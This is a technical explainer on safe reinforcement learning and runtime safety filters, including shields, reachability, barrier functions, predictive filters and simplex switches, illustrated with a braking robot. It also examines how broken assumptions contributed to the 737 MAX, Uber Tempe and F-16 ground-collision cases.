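*Saute RL* (2022) shows how widely episode costs can vary around their average. It measured them during training on a task where a simulated car drives to goals among hazards. The plain Lagrangian method averaged 16.7, with a 90th percentile of 51, and CPO averaged 16.8, with a 90th percentile of 53. PID control lowered the average to 13.7 but had the highest 99th percentile, at 83, compared with 64 for the plain Lagrangian method. A Lagrangian method that constrained conditional value at risk instead of the mean averaged 1.0, and at least 90% of its episodes had no cost. Its task score was 2.72, against 2.91 for the others. Constraining the tail of the cost distribution during training therefore removed most of it in this task, with a modest loss of reward.

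Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran a more recent and broader test in *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods*. They trained three simulated robots on four tasks each, with five random seeds per combination and a cost limit of 25. Besides plain and PID multipliers, they tested active disturbance rejection control (ADRC), which estimates unexplained changes in cost and compensates for them, while gradually lowering the target from the initial cost to the limit. The table gives their PPO results for the wheeled robots, with the mean episode cost over training first, then the share of training episodes that cost more than 25.

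| Task | Plain multiplier | PID | ADRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car, pressing buttons | 84.1 (90%) | 69.0 (85%) | 34.2 (50%) |
| Car, circling | 33.5 (47%) | 31.2 (53%) | 18.9 (21%) |
| Car, pushing a box | 43.4 (68%) | 33.7 (62%) | 29.2 (42%) |
| Racecar, reaching a goal | 54.2 (81%) | 49.0 (72%) | 30.1 (47%) |
| Racecar, pushing a box | 35.5 (58%) | 49.7 (71%) | 29.4 (47%) |

The plain multiplier method's average cost exceeded the limit in all five tasks and was more than three times the limit in the worst. ADRC did better in every task but still exceeded the limit in four. PID did better than the plain method in four tasks and worse in the fifth. Results varied widely between seeds, with a standard deviation of 40.2 around the plain method's mean of 84.1. The learning algorithm also mattered. In the task where a racecar must reach a goal, replacing PPO with TRPO, which has an explicit trust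 region, lowered ADRC's average cost from 30.1 to 22.0. Because these averages cover all of training, including its unsafe beginning, they do not measure the quality of the finished policy.

The four-legged robot stayed well within the same limit of 25, with a highest mean cost of 17.3 across all four tasks and every algorithm, so its results do little to distinguish a good multiplier from a poor one. The same limit is evidently easier for some robots to meet than for others. Yu, Ma and colleagues similarly observe that choosing a suitable threshold takes engineering intuition and varies by task.

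Policies can stay within budget on average in demanding tasks. Yu, Song and colleagues tested their smoothed multiplier on HASARD, a benchmark in which policies act from first-person camera images, with budgets of 5 or 50 depending on the task. In six of 18 combinations of task and difficulty, their PPO version earned more reward than the human baseline while keeping its mean cost within budget. In four of those six, its mean cost was also lower than the human baseline's. However, *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes instability as a recognised problem even for methods with a single multiplier.

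Zhang and colleagues also measured finished policies, on a simulated swimming robot with a speed limit. All four combinations of learning algorithm and multiplier rule that they report had a mean cost below 25:

| Learning algorithm and multiplier | Mean cost | Violation rate |
|---|---|---|
| PPO with PID | 22.4 | 28% |
| PPO with ADRC | 16.8 | 14% |
| TRPO with PID | 21.3 | 38% |
| TRPO with ADRC | 19.0 | 12% |

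On average, all four policies meet the budget they were trained for, but between one in eight and three in eight of their episodes exceed the cost limit of 25, depending on the policy. TRPO with PID has a slightly lower mean cost than PPO with PID, but its violation rate, the share of episodes above the limit, is ten percentage points higher.

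## How a runtime filter can guarantee that a limit is never broken

Unlike a budget on average cost, a runtime filter can prevent every violation, but only if it looks beyond the next state. For example, suppose a robot drives toward a wall at 2 m/s, can brake at up to 2 m/s², and chooses its acceleration every 0.1 s. If its filter rejects only actions that would bring it to the wall within the next step, the robot can coast until it is 0.2 m away, the distance it covers in one step. Stopping from 2 m/s takes 1 m, so even under full braking the robot hits the wall at about 1.8 m/s.

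*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes the constraint set, which contains every state that meets the limit now, from the safe set, which contains only those states from which the system can also keep meeting it. The robot left the safe set about half a second before it hit the wall.

### The safe set and the least restrictive filter

A set S of states is safe, or control-invariant, under two conditions:

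- No state in S breaks the limit.
- From every state in S, at least one available action is certain to keep the system in S.

The second condition applies again at each new state, so a system that starts in S can stay there forever. Merging two such sets gives another safe set, so there is a largest one, which control engineers call the viability kernel. Many filters use a smaller set because it is easier to compute. Their guarantee is just as strong, but they override some harmless actions.

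A robot that brakes at rate b from speed v travels v²/(2b) before it stops. Its state is therefore safe if

v²/(2b) ≤ distance to the wall

Hobbs and colleagues give the equivalent condition for a spacecraft approaching an object. It describes the largest safe set, because from any state outside that set, even full braking cannot keep the spacecraft safe.

Suppose the robot is 1.2 m from the wall at 2 m/s. It needs 1.0 m to stop, so its current state is safe. The filter works out where each proposed action would leave it after 0.1 s:

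| Proposed action | New speed | Distance left | Distance needed | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerate at 1 m/s² | 2.1 m/s | 0.995 m | 1.10 m | override |
| Coast | 2.0 m/s | 1.000 m | 1.00 m | allow |
| Brake at 2 m/s² | 1.8 m/s | 1.010 m | 0.81 m | allow |

A filter that checked only the current state would let the robot accelerate and then intervene one step too late. Coasting uses up the whole 0.2 m margin, after which the filter allows only full braking and the robot stops just as it touches the wall. If touching counts as a collision, the engineer subtracts a clearance from the measured distance.

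The least restrictive filter changes an action only if the action could take the system out of the safe set:

action taken = the policy's action, if every possible next state is in S; otherwise, an action that keeps the system in S

When S is the viability kernel, no filter can allow more actions and still guarantee the limit, because any additional action could lead to a state from which no later actions can rule out breaking the limit.

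This rule does not specify which replacement to use. *On Safety and Liveness Filtering Using Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (2023) examines a filter that follows the original controller up to the boundary of the safe set and then applies the control that best avoids failure. The system avoided obstacles, but its commands jumped back and forth to the limits of its actuators. Hobbs and colleagues warn that such chatter can wear out hardware and give passengers a rough ride. Engineers can reduce it by delaying the return to the original controller or blending the two commands near the boundary.

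### Shields: solving a safety game backward

For systems with finitely many states, a computer can find the safe set exactly. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) starts from a precise specification of the limit and an abstraction, a simplified model that includes every way the environment might respond to an action. It combines the two into a game in which the controller picks the actions, the environment picks the responses, and the controller wins if play never reaches a bad state.

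One example is a 100-litre hot-water tank that must never overflow or run dry. An open valve lets in 1 to 2 litres per second, users draw off 0 to 1 litre per second, and each valve setting must last at least three seconds to limit wear. The resulting game has 602 states.

The solution works backward from the overflow. An open valve can add 2 litres in a second, so a level of 98 litres or more is unsafe if the valve must stay open for one more second. The threshold falls to 96 litres for two more seconds and 94 for three. The shield therefore forbids opening the valve above 93 litres. By the same reasoning, it keeps an open valve open until the level reaches 4 litres, because users could draw off 3 litres before a closed valve may open again.

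The algorithm first marks the bad states. It then marks every state from which every available action could lead to a marked state, and repeats this step until there are no new states to mark. The unmarked states form the safe set, and the shield allows an action only if all its possible outcomes are in that set. Alshiekh and colleagues prove that such a shield enforces the specification, and that it blocks an action only if some environment consistent with the abstraction could then cause a violation.

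According to the review *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the computing time is proportional to the size of the game graph, which grows quickly with the number of variables. Engineers shrink the graph by leaving out details that don't affect safety, such as a drone's destination. The best methods can then handle billions of states, but real applications may need many more.

If the game's states record only positions, limits on motion make the game even larger. Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner (2026), in *Shielding for Higher-Order Safety*, prove that a shield must store the last two positions to enforce a limit on acceleration, and the last three for a limit on jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes. With 100 possible positions, there are 10,000 histories for acceleration and a million for jerk. The three researchers reduce the computation by solving the game for the speed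 limit first and discarding every history that breaks it.

### Reachability: the same computation for continuous states

Hamilton–Jacobi reachability extends the backward computation to continuous motion. Let g(s) be zero when state s meets the limit and positive when it breaks it. The method computes

V(s) = max over disturbances, min over actions, max over time of g(sₜ)

V(s) is the worst violation that can follow from state s when the controller minimizes the violation and the disturbances maximize it. The safe set consists of the states where V is zero.

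The usual algorithm computes V on a grid. With 100 points per variable, the braking robot's distance and speed need 10,000 grid points, and a system with six variables needs a trillion. Ganai, Gao and Herbert (2024), in *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning*, report that engineers have used the grid method in practice on systems with at most six variables. But once V has been computed, checking an action takes little more than looking up a value.

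Neural networks can learn an approximation of V for much larger systems. Ganai and colleagues list results for states with up to 112 dimensions, including lidar readings. A learned V can wrongly label a state as safe, so it supports a hard guarantee only if someone verifies it. *Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates* (2026) formally verifies that a fixed backup policy keeps the system inside the learned set. The filter then only needs to predict one step ahead and evaluate the network. The proof covers a neural-network approximation of how the system moves under the backup policy, so extending it to the real system also requires a bound on the approximation error.

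### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function turns the safe set into a condition on a single step. The function h is zero or positive inside the set and negative outside it. Schoellig, Müller and colleagues (2026), in *A Decade of Learning-Based Control*, give the discrete condition, which in its simplest form reads

h(sₜ₊₁) − h(sₜ) ≥ −α h(sₜ), with 0 < α ≤ 1

Equivalently, h(sₜ₊₁) must be at least (1 − α) h(sₜ). If h starts at zero or above, it can never become negative. At each step, the filter solves a small optimisation problem to find the permitted action closest to the policy's proposal:

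minimise (a − a_policy)² over available actions a

subject to h(f(s, a)) ≥ (1 − α) h(s)

Here f(s, a) is the next state the model predicts. For the braking robot, h can be the spare stopping distance, which is the distance to the wall minus v²/4. At 1.2 m from the wall and 2 m/s, h is 0.2 m. With α = 1, the robot may use all 0.2 m in one step, and the filter allows the same actions as the least restrictive filter. With α = 0.5, the robot must keep at least 0.1 m after the step, so it brakes earlier and more gently.

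A valid barrier function must leave at least one permitted action in every safe state. The spare stopping distance meets this requirement because full braking leaves it unchanged. The distance to the wall alone fails it, even though that distance becomes negative only when the robot passes the wall. With α = 0.5, using this distance as the barrier function lets the robot coast at 2 m/s until it is 0.2 m away. The condition then requires the robot to stay at least 0.1 m from the wall, but the hardest braking would leave only 0.01 m, so the optimisation has no solution.

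The online problem stays small even for systems with many variables, because it looks only one step ahead. In continuous time, if the system's motion depends linearly on the control input, the problem is a quadratic program, which computers solve quickly. Finding h is harder, especially for nonlinear systems with limited actuators. Hobbs and colleagues note that software can search for such functions when the equations of motion are polynomials, though the search takes moderate to heavy computation. The functions engineers find usually cover only part of the largest safe set.

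### Filters that simulate the fallback

A predictive safety filter avoids computing a large safe set by searching for a safe plan at every step. It needs a model and a small terminal set in which a simple controller can keep the system safe forever. For the robot, this can be any standstill before the wall. The optimisation over the next T steps is:

minimise (a₀ − a_policy)² over plans a₀, a₁, …, a_{T−1}

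subject to every predicted state and action meeting the limits, and the final state lying in the terminal set

The filter carries out only a₀ and then plans again. If the model is exact, the problem never becomes unsolvable, because the rest of the previous plan, followed by one step of the terminal controller, is always a valid new plan.

A longer horizon T lets the filter certify more states. From 2 m/s, the robot needs ten steps of full braking to stop, so a plan that coasts for one step first takes 11. With a horizon of five steps, the filter could not certify any speed above 1 m/s, even if the wall were far away. Schoellig and colleagues describe this as moving the computation from the design stage to operation. The optimisation is a quadratic program for linear motion with simple limits, but a harder, nonconvex problem for nonlinear motion.

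Model predictive shielding replaces the search with one simulation, which runs the policy for one step and then a fixed fallback for a set time. The fallback takes over unless the whole simulated path meets the limits and ends in the terminal set. This test can fail even when continuing with the policy would be safe. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (Kim, Menon and colleagues, 2026) compares the method with gatekeeper, which simulates several switching times and accepts the policy's action if any of them gives a safe path.

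In one simulation, a robot must travel down a narrow hallway with a side pocket while an obstacle as wide as the hallway sweeps through at twice the robot's top speed. With model predictive shielding, the robot used its original controller 55% of the time and kept retreating to the pocket, so it never reached its goal. With backup CBF, which builds a barrier function from the simulated fallback, it used the original controller only 29% of the time and also failed to finish. With gatekeeper, it used the original controller 88% of the time, let the obstacle pass once, and then continued to the goal. All three methods kept the robot safe, but it reached its goal with only one of them, so a safety guarantee does not ensure that a system can complete its task.

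These filters run fast enough for real-time use. In a driving simulation with eight state variables, more than the grid method handles in practice, Kim and colleagues measured average times per decision of 2.6 ms for model predictive shielding, 3.6 ms for gatekeeper and 27.9 ms for Backup CBF, against an update interval of 50 ms. Simulating further ahead covers more states, but it adds computation and gives errors in the model more time to grow.

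### The simplex switch

The simplex architecture pairs a complex, unverified controller with a simpler one that engineers trust. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) calls these the high-performance and high-assurance controllers, and describes a decision module that switches between them. When the high-performance controller's action might be unsafe, the high-assurance controller takes over completely. The high-performance controller can be a learned policy of any complexity, because the proof covers only the high-assurance controller and the decision module.

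The F-16's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System works this way, with a pilot in place of the policy. It continually simulates one manoeuvre, rolling the wings level and pulling up, and starts it when the predicted path, with a buffer, meets the terrain. Hobbs and colleagues describe an incident in May 2016 in which a student passed out in a 9 g turn and the aircraft lost more than 9,000 feet in under ten seconds. The system performed the manoeuvre, and the aircraft recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground. To find out when an intervention would annoy pilots, researchers had them fly toward the ground and pull up when they felt they had to. The designers concluded that the system should act only when less than 1.5 seconds remained to avoid a crash.

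Other simplex designs compute the switching rule in advance. They find the recoverable states, from which the trusted controller can keep the system safe. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) explains that designers commonly shrink this set by the largest change in state possible in one time step, and switch to the trusted controller as soon as the system leaves the smaller set. At 2 m/s, accelerating at 1 m/s² for one step reduces the braking robot's spare stopping distance by 0.31 m. If that is the hardest it can accelerate, a switch that ignores the proposed action must hand control to the trusted controller whenever less than 0.31 m is left.

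This check takes very little computation during operation, but someone has to verify the trusted backup controller and find the states from which it can recover. If that set of states is small, the system switches controllers often. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) says that describing this set is the main constraint on safe switching, and that some designs now certify safety during operation instead. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) proves that such checks can replace advance verification of the backup controller. In one of its case studies, neural networks provably prevented collisions in groups of F-16s, even though they sometimes issued unsafe commands.

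The designer must also decide when the switch hands control back. An unlatched switch returns control as soon as the danger condition ends, while a latched one waits for a separate release condition, such as a flight path clear of the terrain.

The filters respond differently to the same proposals when the robot is 1.2 m from the wall at 2 m/s:

| Filter | Policy proposes accelerating at 1 m/s² | Policy proposes coasting |
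|---|---|---|
| Shield that picks the nearest safe action | coast | coast |
| Barrier function, α = 1 | coast | coast |
| Barrier function, α = 0.5 | brake at 0.98 m/s² | brake at 0.98 m/s² |
| Predictive safety filter, 11 or more steps | coast | coast |
| Model predictive shielding | brake at 2 m/s² | coast |
| Simplex switch that ignores the proposal | brake at 2 m/s² | brake at 2 m/s² |

All of these responses keep the robot in the safe set. A filter that intervenes rarely can still intervene strongly. Model predictive shielding overrides only one of the two proposals, but when it does, it brakes twice as hard as the barrier function with α = 0.5.

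### Masking actions before the choice, or replacing them after it

A shield can remove unsafe actions before the policy chooses, or check the policy's choice and replace it if it is unsafe. Alshiekh and colleagues call these preemptive and post-posed shielding. In the braking example, a preemptive shield would let the policy choose only between coasting and braking. If the policy chose to accelerate, a post-posed shield would substitute coasting or braking.

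Masking lets the policy pick the best of the safe actions, but the policy must accept a changing list of allowed actions. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* points out that common algorithms, including PPO, have versions that can do this. Replacing unsafe actions works with any finished policy, including one trained without a shield, but the shield has no information about which safe action serves the task best. Alshiekh and colleagues suggest having the policy rank its actions so that the shield can choose the highest-ranked safe one.

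Replacing actions also complicates training, because the policy did not propose the action that earned the reward. Alshiekh and colleagues consider either penalising the unsafe proposal or crediting it with the reward that the replacement earned. With either method, the trained policy may still propose unsafe actions, so the shield must stay in place after training. The 2025 review recommends crediting the reward to the action actually taken, because crediting the unsafe proposal gives the learner inaccurate information about what that action does.

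### Absolute and probabilistic shields

An absolute shield allows an action only if the system can avoid failure whatever the environment does within the model. It treats a one-in-a-billion gust like an everyday breeze, so in some systems it finds no safe action at all. A probabilistic shield uses a model that gives the chance of each outcome. It allows an action if

the lowest achievable probability of reaching a bad state within the next H steps ≤ ε

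"Lowest achievable" means the calculation assumes the safest possible choices afterward. The policy may not make those choices, so the risk over a whole run can exceed ε. The horizon H is finite because a small risk that recurs forever eventually becomes a near certainty. The computing time is proportional to the number of states, the number of actions and H.

*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* shows the effect of ε with a simulated delivery drone. At each step, the wind has a 5% chance of pushing the drone off course, and the shield looks 20 steps ahead. With ε = 0, the drone learned to fly all the way around a building. With ε = 0.03 or 0.05, it learned to fly between the buildings, slightly farther from the walls than a drone without a shield. It also collected more reward than with ε = 0. Choosing ε requires judging how much risk is acceptable, which can't be determined mathematically.

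### The guarantee and its premises

The hard guarantee has the same form for all five constructions. Suppose that:

1. The written limit captures the failure that matters, and the filter knows the current state accurately enough to check it.
2. The model includes every next state that the real system could reach from the current state and action, with all disturbances and delays.
3. The system starts in the safe set S.
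4. No state in S breaks the limit, and from every state in S the filter can find an available action that is certain to keep the system in S without breaking the limit on the way.
5. In every control cycle, the filter finishes on time and the actuators carry out the action it selects.

Then the system never breaks the limit, whatever the policy proposes.

The proof is by induction. By premise 3, the system starts in S. Whenever it is in S, premise 4 guarantees that some action will keep it there. The filter passes the proposed action if it keeps the system in S and otherwise substitutes one that does. Premises 1, 2 and 5 ensure that the real system does what the filter calculated, so it is still in S at the next step, and therefore at every later step.

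A predictive filter or model predictive shield does not write out S. S is the set of states from which its search or simulation succeeds, so premise 4 depends on the terminal set and on the solver finding a plan whenever one exists. Premise 2 lets designers trade performance for robustness. If the robot's brakes are guaranteed to deliver only 1.6 m/s², the safe set must be computed with that figure. The robot would then need 1.25 m to stop from 2 m/s, so 1.2 m from the wall would be too close. Premise 5 applies to software as well as motors. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) notes that a simplex system is safe only if its decision module and safety controller run correctly in every cycle, which an operating system crash can prevent.

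None of the guarantee's premises concern the policy. As Hobbs and colleagues point out, engineers can retrain or replace the main controller without verifying the filter again, and a more complex controller does not make the proof harder. The guarantee also doesn't depend on how often each situation occurs, so a filter whose model includes icy roads still prevents every violation in a winter when ice is more common than usual.

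## What a runtime guarantee assumes, and what happens when an assumption is false

A filter's guarantee holds only if its assumptions are true. If one is false, the system can break the limit even when the filter does every calculation correctly.

### A limit that leaves something out

The braking robot's filter keeps the front of the robot from hitting the wall. Suppose a worker loads a shelf onto the robot and it sticks out 0.3 m past the front. If the robot brakes as late as the filter allows, the shelf hits the wall at 1.1 m/s while the filter still records 0.3 m of clearance. Adding 0.3 m to the required clearance fixes this, but someone has to notice the shelf first. Checking the proof would not reveal the mistake, because the proof covers only the limit the engineers wrote down.

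### A floor more slippery than the model

The filter also relies on a model of the brakes. It assumes that they can slow the robot at 2 m/s², so it lets the robot coast at 2 m/s from 1.2 m to 1.0 m from the wall and then brakes fully. On a wet floor, the true deceleration might be only 1.5 m/s². After 1 m of braking, the robot's speed is

√(2² − 2 × 1.5 × 1.0) = 1 m/s

and it hits the wall at that speed, although the filter worked as designed. Stopping from 2 m/s on this floor takes 1.33 m, so the robot was already outside the true safe set at 1.2 m. Full braking from there would only have reduced the impact speed to 0.63 m/s.

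New measurements reveal the error too late. After 0.1 s of braking, the robot is still moving at 1.85 m/s and has 0.81 m left. It needs 0.86 m to stop according to the filter's model, so the filter can now detect the error, but the brakes are already fully on.

Small errors in the model matter more than one might expect. For a robot that starts braking at the last moment the filter permits,

impact speed = initial speed × √(1 − true deceleration / assumed deceleration)

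If its brakes are 25% weaker than assumed, the robot reaches the wall at half the speed it had when it began braking, and even a 5% shortfall leaves it with 22% of that speed.

The usual remedy is a robust margin. As in the previous section, the engineers compute the safe set for the weakest braking the robot might have. If they assume 1.5 m/s², the robot stops in time on the wet floor, but it must drive more slowly on every other floor. At 1 m from the wall, a filter designed for braking at 2 m/s² allows a speed of 2 m/s. A filter designed for 1.5 m/s² allows 1.7 m/s, and one designed for spilled oil, at 0.5 m/s², allows 1 m/s. If the engineers can't set a minimum for the grip, no moving state is safe and the robot must stand still. They could instead have the robot estimate its grip as it drives, but then the guarantee depends on the estimate.

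### One faulty sensor: the Boeing 737 MAX

A filter also needs an accurate measurement of the current state. If the robot's distance sensor reads 0.2 m too far, the filter lets it coast to 0.8 m from the wall before braking, and even on a dry floor it hits the wall at 0.89 m/s. Engineers who know that the error never exceeds 0.2 m can subtract that amount from every reading, but a badly calibrated sensor can have a larger error than they planned for.

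This happened on the Boeing 737 MAX, an airliner with an automatic function called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). Boeing added MCAS to give the controls the feel that regulations require when the nose is high, so it was not strictly a safety filter, but it worked like one. When the measured angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air) became too large, MCAS pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser on the tail, without any command from the pilots.

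The *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) by Indonesia's KNKT describes the first of two fatal crashes. Lion Air flight 610 had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one. A repair shop had miscalibrated that sensor, and it read about 21° higher than the other. MCAS therefore pushed the nose down although the aircraft was not close to a stall. The captain countered with the electric trim switches on his control column, but releasing them reset MCAS, which could then act again after five seconds. The flight log lists 21 activations in just over five minutes. The captain then handed control to the first officer, who did not correct enough for the next activation, and the aircraft dived into the sea. All 189 people on board died.

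The written limit was wrong as well as the sensor. Boeing had limited each activation to moving the stabiliser by at most 2.5°, but each one started from where the previous one had left it. Small permitted movements could therefore add up to a large one, just as the costs permitted at each step can add up over an episode.

Boeing assumed in its safety analysis that the pilots would prevent this by responding within three seconds and undoing each movement. In the simulator, it tested an unwanted movement of 0.6°, the most MCAS could command at high speed, but not the 2.5° possible at low speed. Its engineers and test pilots had discussed repeated activations and judged them no worse than a single one. KNKT found that the crew on the same aircraft's previous flight needed three minutes and 40 seconds to understand the problem. They then switched off the electric trim and landed safely.

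*Summary of the FAA's Review of the Boeing 737 MAX* (FAA, the US aviation regulator, 2020) describes the redesign. MCAS now compares both sensors and does not act if they differ by more than 5.5°. It can act only once each time the angle of attack rises too high, and it does not move the stabiliser so far that the pilots can no longer control the aircraft with the column alone.

Comparing two sensors can show that one is wrong but not which one, so the automatic system has to shut off when they disagree. That is acceptable for MCAS, because losing it mainly changes how the controls feel. A robot near a wall can't safely continue without its filter, so it would have to stop whenever its two distance sensors disagreed.

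### When no safe action is left

Sometimes the filter's information is accurate but no safe action is available. Suppose a person steps out 0.9 m in front of the robot while it is moving at 2 m/s. It needs 1 m to stop, so its spare stopping distance h is −0.1 m, and full braking leaves h unchanged. With α = 0.5, the barrier condition from the previous section requires h to rise to at least −0.05 m within one step. No action achieves this, so the optimisation is infeasible.

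The proof does not cover what happens next. If the software falls back on the policy's proposal to coast, the robot hits the person at 2 m/s. Full braking would reduce that to 0.63 m/s. A slack variable ξ lets the filter find such an action by allowing a violation at a price ρ:

minimise (a − a_policy)² + ρξ over available actions a and ξ ≥ 0

subject to h(f(s, a)) ≥ (1 − α) h(s) − ξ

With ρ = 50, the solution is full braking with a slack of 0.05 m. The optimisation now always has a solution, but the hard limit has become soft. The penalty weight ρ acts like the Lagrange multiplier in constrained training, but it is fixed and applies at every step.

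If ρ is too low, the filter will violate a limit that it could have met. For example, when the robot is 1.2 m from the wall, with α = 1, and the policy proposes accelerating at 1 m/s², coasting satisfies the barrier condition. With ρ = 50, the filter makes the robot coast. With ρ = 10, it lets the robot accelerate at 0.46 m/s², because the violation adds less to the filter's objective than departing further from the policy would. Preventing this violation requires a ρ of about 19, while full braking in front of the person requires about 42, so the designer has to choose a value high enough for every state.

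Some designers penalise ξ² instead of ξ, which makes the optimisation smoother. But tiny violations then add almost nothing to the objective, so no finite penalty weight removes them entirely. In the same state with ρ = 50, the robot would accelerate at 0.63 m/s².

### A late filter and a disconnected one: the Uber crash in Tempe

A correct decision can also come too late. If the braking robot's filter misses one 0.1 s cycle while the robot coasts, the robot travels another 0.2 m and hits the wall at 0.89 m/s, just as it did with the faulty distance sensor. Engineers can include the longest possible delay in the model, which adds 0.2 m to the stopping distance for every cycle of delay at this speed. They must also make sure every command passes through the filter.

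In March 2018, a test car controlled by Uber's automated driving system killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) found that the system detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. But its design did not account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. It classified her at different times as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, and discarded her previous movements each time the classification changed. It therefore failed to predict that she would cross the car's path.

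The system detected the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact and then, as designed, withheld braking for one second, during which the car travelled about 19 m. Uber had added this delay because it was concerned that false alarms would cause extreme manoeuvres. By then, the strongest braking the system was allowed to use could not prevent the collision, so it began only a gradual slowdown and sounded an alert. The car hit Herzberg at about 39 mph.

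Uber's rule allowed hard braking only if it would avoid a collision, although a slower impact does less harm. The benefit of braking immediately would have depended on another setting, the rate at which braking could build up. A rough calculation from the recorded speeds gives an impact at about 35 mph with the rate Uber allowed at the time, and about 23 mph with the faster rate it adopted after the crash.

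The car, a Volvo, came with its own emergency braking, which could have acted as an independent filter. Uber's setup switched it off whenever the automated system was driving. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements with the braking active. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Volvo assumed ideal sensors, so the results probably overstate the protection somewhat.

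Early coverage only partly explained why emergency braking was off. The Los Angeles Times (2018) reported from the preliminary investigation that it was off "to reduce the potential for erratic vehicle behavior". According to the NTSB's final report, Volvo's system was off because its radar used the same frequencies as Uber's and because the brake module had no rule for choosing between two braking commands. Concern about false alarms explains the one-second delay in Uber's own system.

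That left the human operator as the fallback. She was looking down towards her phone, which was streaming a television show, and looked up about one second before impact. The NTSB named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, and listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment and oversight of operators among the contributing factors. Uber and Boeing had both counted on a person to correct the machine within seconds, without showing that people would reliably do so.

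Uber later moved its radar to other frequencies, agreed with Volvo on rules for conflicting brake commands, and left Volvo's braking on. It also removed the one-second delay and let its own system brake hard even when braking could only make a collision less severe. Uber reported no increase in false alarms, but it was then testing at no more than 25 mph, down from 45 mph before the crash.

### Interventions that pilots will accept: the F-16

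Uber's concern about false alarms was reasonable, because needless emergency braking can itself cause a crash. The designers of the F-16's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) dealt with this problem by ranking their requirements, which Airman Magazine's *Point Of Recovery* lists in order as "do no harm, do not interfere, and prevent collisions". The first requirement forbids manoeuvres that exceed the limits of the aircraft or pilot, or that put either in danger. The second lets pilots fly low, attack ground targets and keep close formation without interruption. *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System design, integration, & flight test* also ranks preventing nuisance warnings above recovering the aircraft.

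This order reverses that of the least restrictive filter, which puts preventing violations first and minimising interference second. The reversed order makes sense for a fighter jet. According to Air Combat Command, the recovery includes a climb at 5 g, which could be dangerous in close formation. Pilots would also have good reason to switch off a system that kept interrupting them, and would then lose its protection.

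The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014, and Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* puts the total at 12 aircraft and 13 pilots. These counts are evidence that the system helps, but they don't include crashes it failed to prevent or interventions pilots didn't need.

Auto GCAS does not offer a hard guarantee. The Air Force Research Laboratory attributes 75% of F-16 fatalities to pilots flying a working aircraft into the ground, and estimates that the system can prevent 98% of these accidents. It also depends on its inputs, which include a digital terrain map and the aircraft's position and velocity (Doby, 2014, *F-16 collision-avoidance system could save lives*), so an error in the map could hide a hill. Edwards Air Force Base describes years of small changes to the predicted flight paths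 and altitude buffers, both to widen protection and to reduce nuisance interventions.

### Learned filters under heavy noise

When a model is inaccurate or slow to compute, engineers can train the filter itself. *Verifiable Model-Free Safety Filters via Reinforcement Learning* (Yin, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compared three filters in simulation: a standard predictive safety filter with a linear model, an ordinary neural network trained by reinforcement learning, and a new design. The new design kept the form of a predictive filter, a small quadratic program, but learned its constraints by trial and error.

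They added random noise to the controller's proposed actions and shifted the noise's average further from zero at each higher noise level. In theory, the noise should not cause violations, because a filter's guarantee holds whatever the controller proposes. The table gives the share of steps that broke a limit, over 100 episodes for each setting. The cart-pole is a cart that balances a pole, and the double integrator is a mass that speeds up or slows down under a force.

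| Task and noise level | No filter | Predictive filter | Neural network | Learned quadratic program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole, holding still, 5 | 78.67% | 0% | 7.37% | 0% |
| Cart-pole, holding still, 8 | 85.31% | infeasible | 9.56% | 0% |
| Cart-pole, following a path, 5 | 23.31% | 68.08% | 0% | 0% |
| Cart-pole, following a path, 8 | 97.33% | infeasible | 0.67% | 0% |
| Double integrator, holding still, 2 | 81.34% | infeasible | 17.67% | 0% |

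In the third row, the predictive filter did worse than no filter. A likely cause is its linear approximation of the cart-pole, whose real motion is nonlinear. On a third system, a set of four connected water tanks, all three filters prevented every violation even at the highest noise level.

The predictive filter's short planning horizon can't fully explain the infeasible cases on the double integrator. Yin and colleagues attribute infeasible cases to this horizon because it lets the filter follow the controller into states with no safe plan. But the double integrator's motion is linear, so a linear model can describe it exactly. With an exact model and a valid terminal set, a predictive filter that starts with a safe plan always has another one, however short its horizon. Some other assumption must have failed. For example, the starting state may have had no safe plan, the system may not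 have been able to stay in the terminal set, or the solver may have made numerical errors.

The learned quadratic program had no violations in any test, but 100 episodes per setting are too few to rule out rare failures. On the cart-pole, it needed about 60,000 arithmetic operations per step, compared with 2.2 million for the predictive filter. Yin and colleagues provide a mathematical certificate for their filter, but it requires a known linear system and a solver that runs until it finds the exact optimum. The cart-pole is not linear, and they stop the solver after a small number of iterations, such as ten, to keep the filter fast, so the certificate does not account for the lack of violations on the cart-pole. The plain neural network has no such certificate, and its violation rate reached 17.67%.

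### Scattered violations and repeated ones

A policy that meets a budget of 0.01 collisions per trip will have about ten collisions in 1,000 trips, a number its designers accepted in advance. A filter whose assumptions hold will have none. But if the filter assumes a dry floor and the floor is wet, a robot whose policy always drives as fast as the filter allows will hit the wall on all 1,000 trips, as will every other robot in the building with the same filter and policy. A wet floor can also push a policy trained on dry floors far over its budget, but the budget's users already expect some collisions and have a reason to count them.

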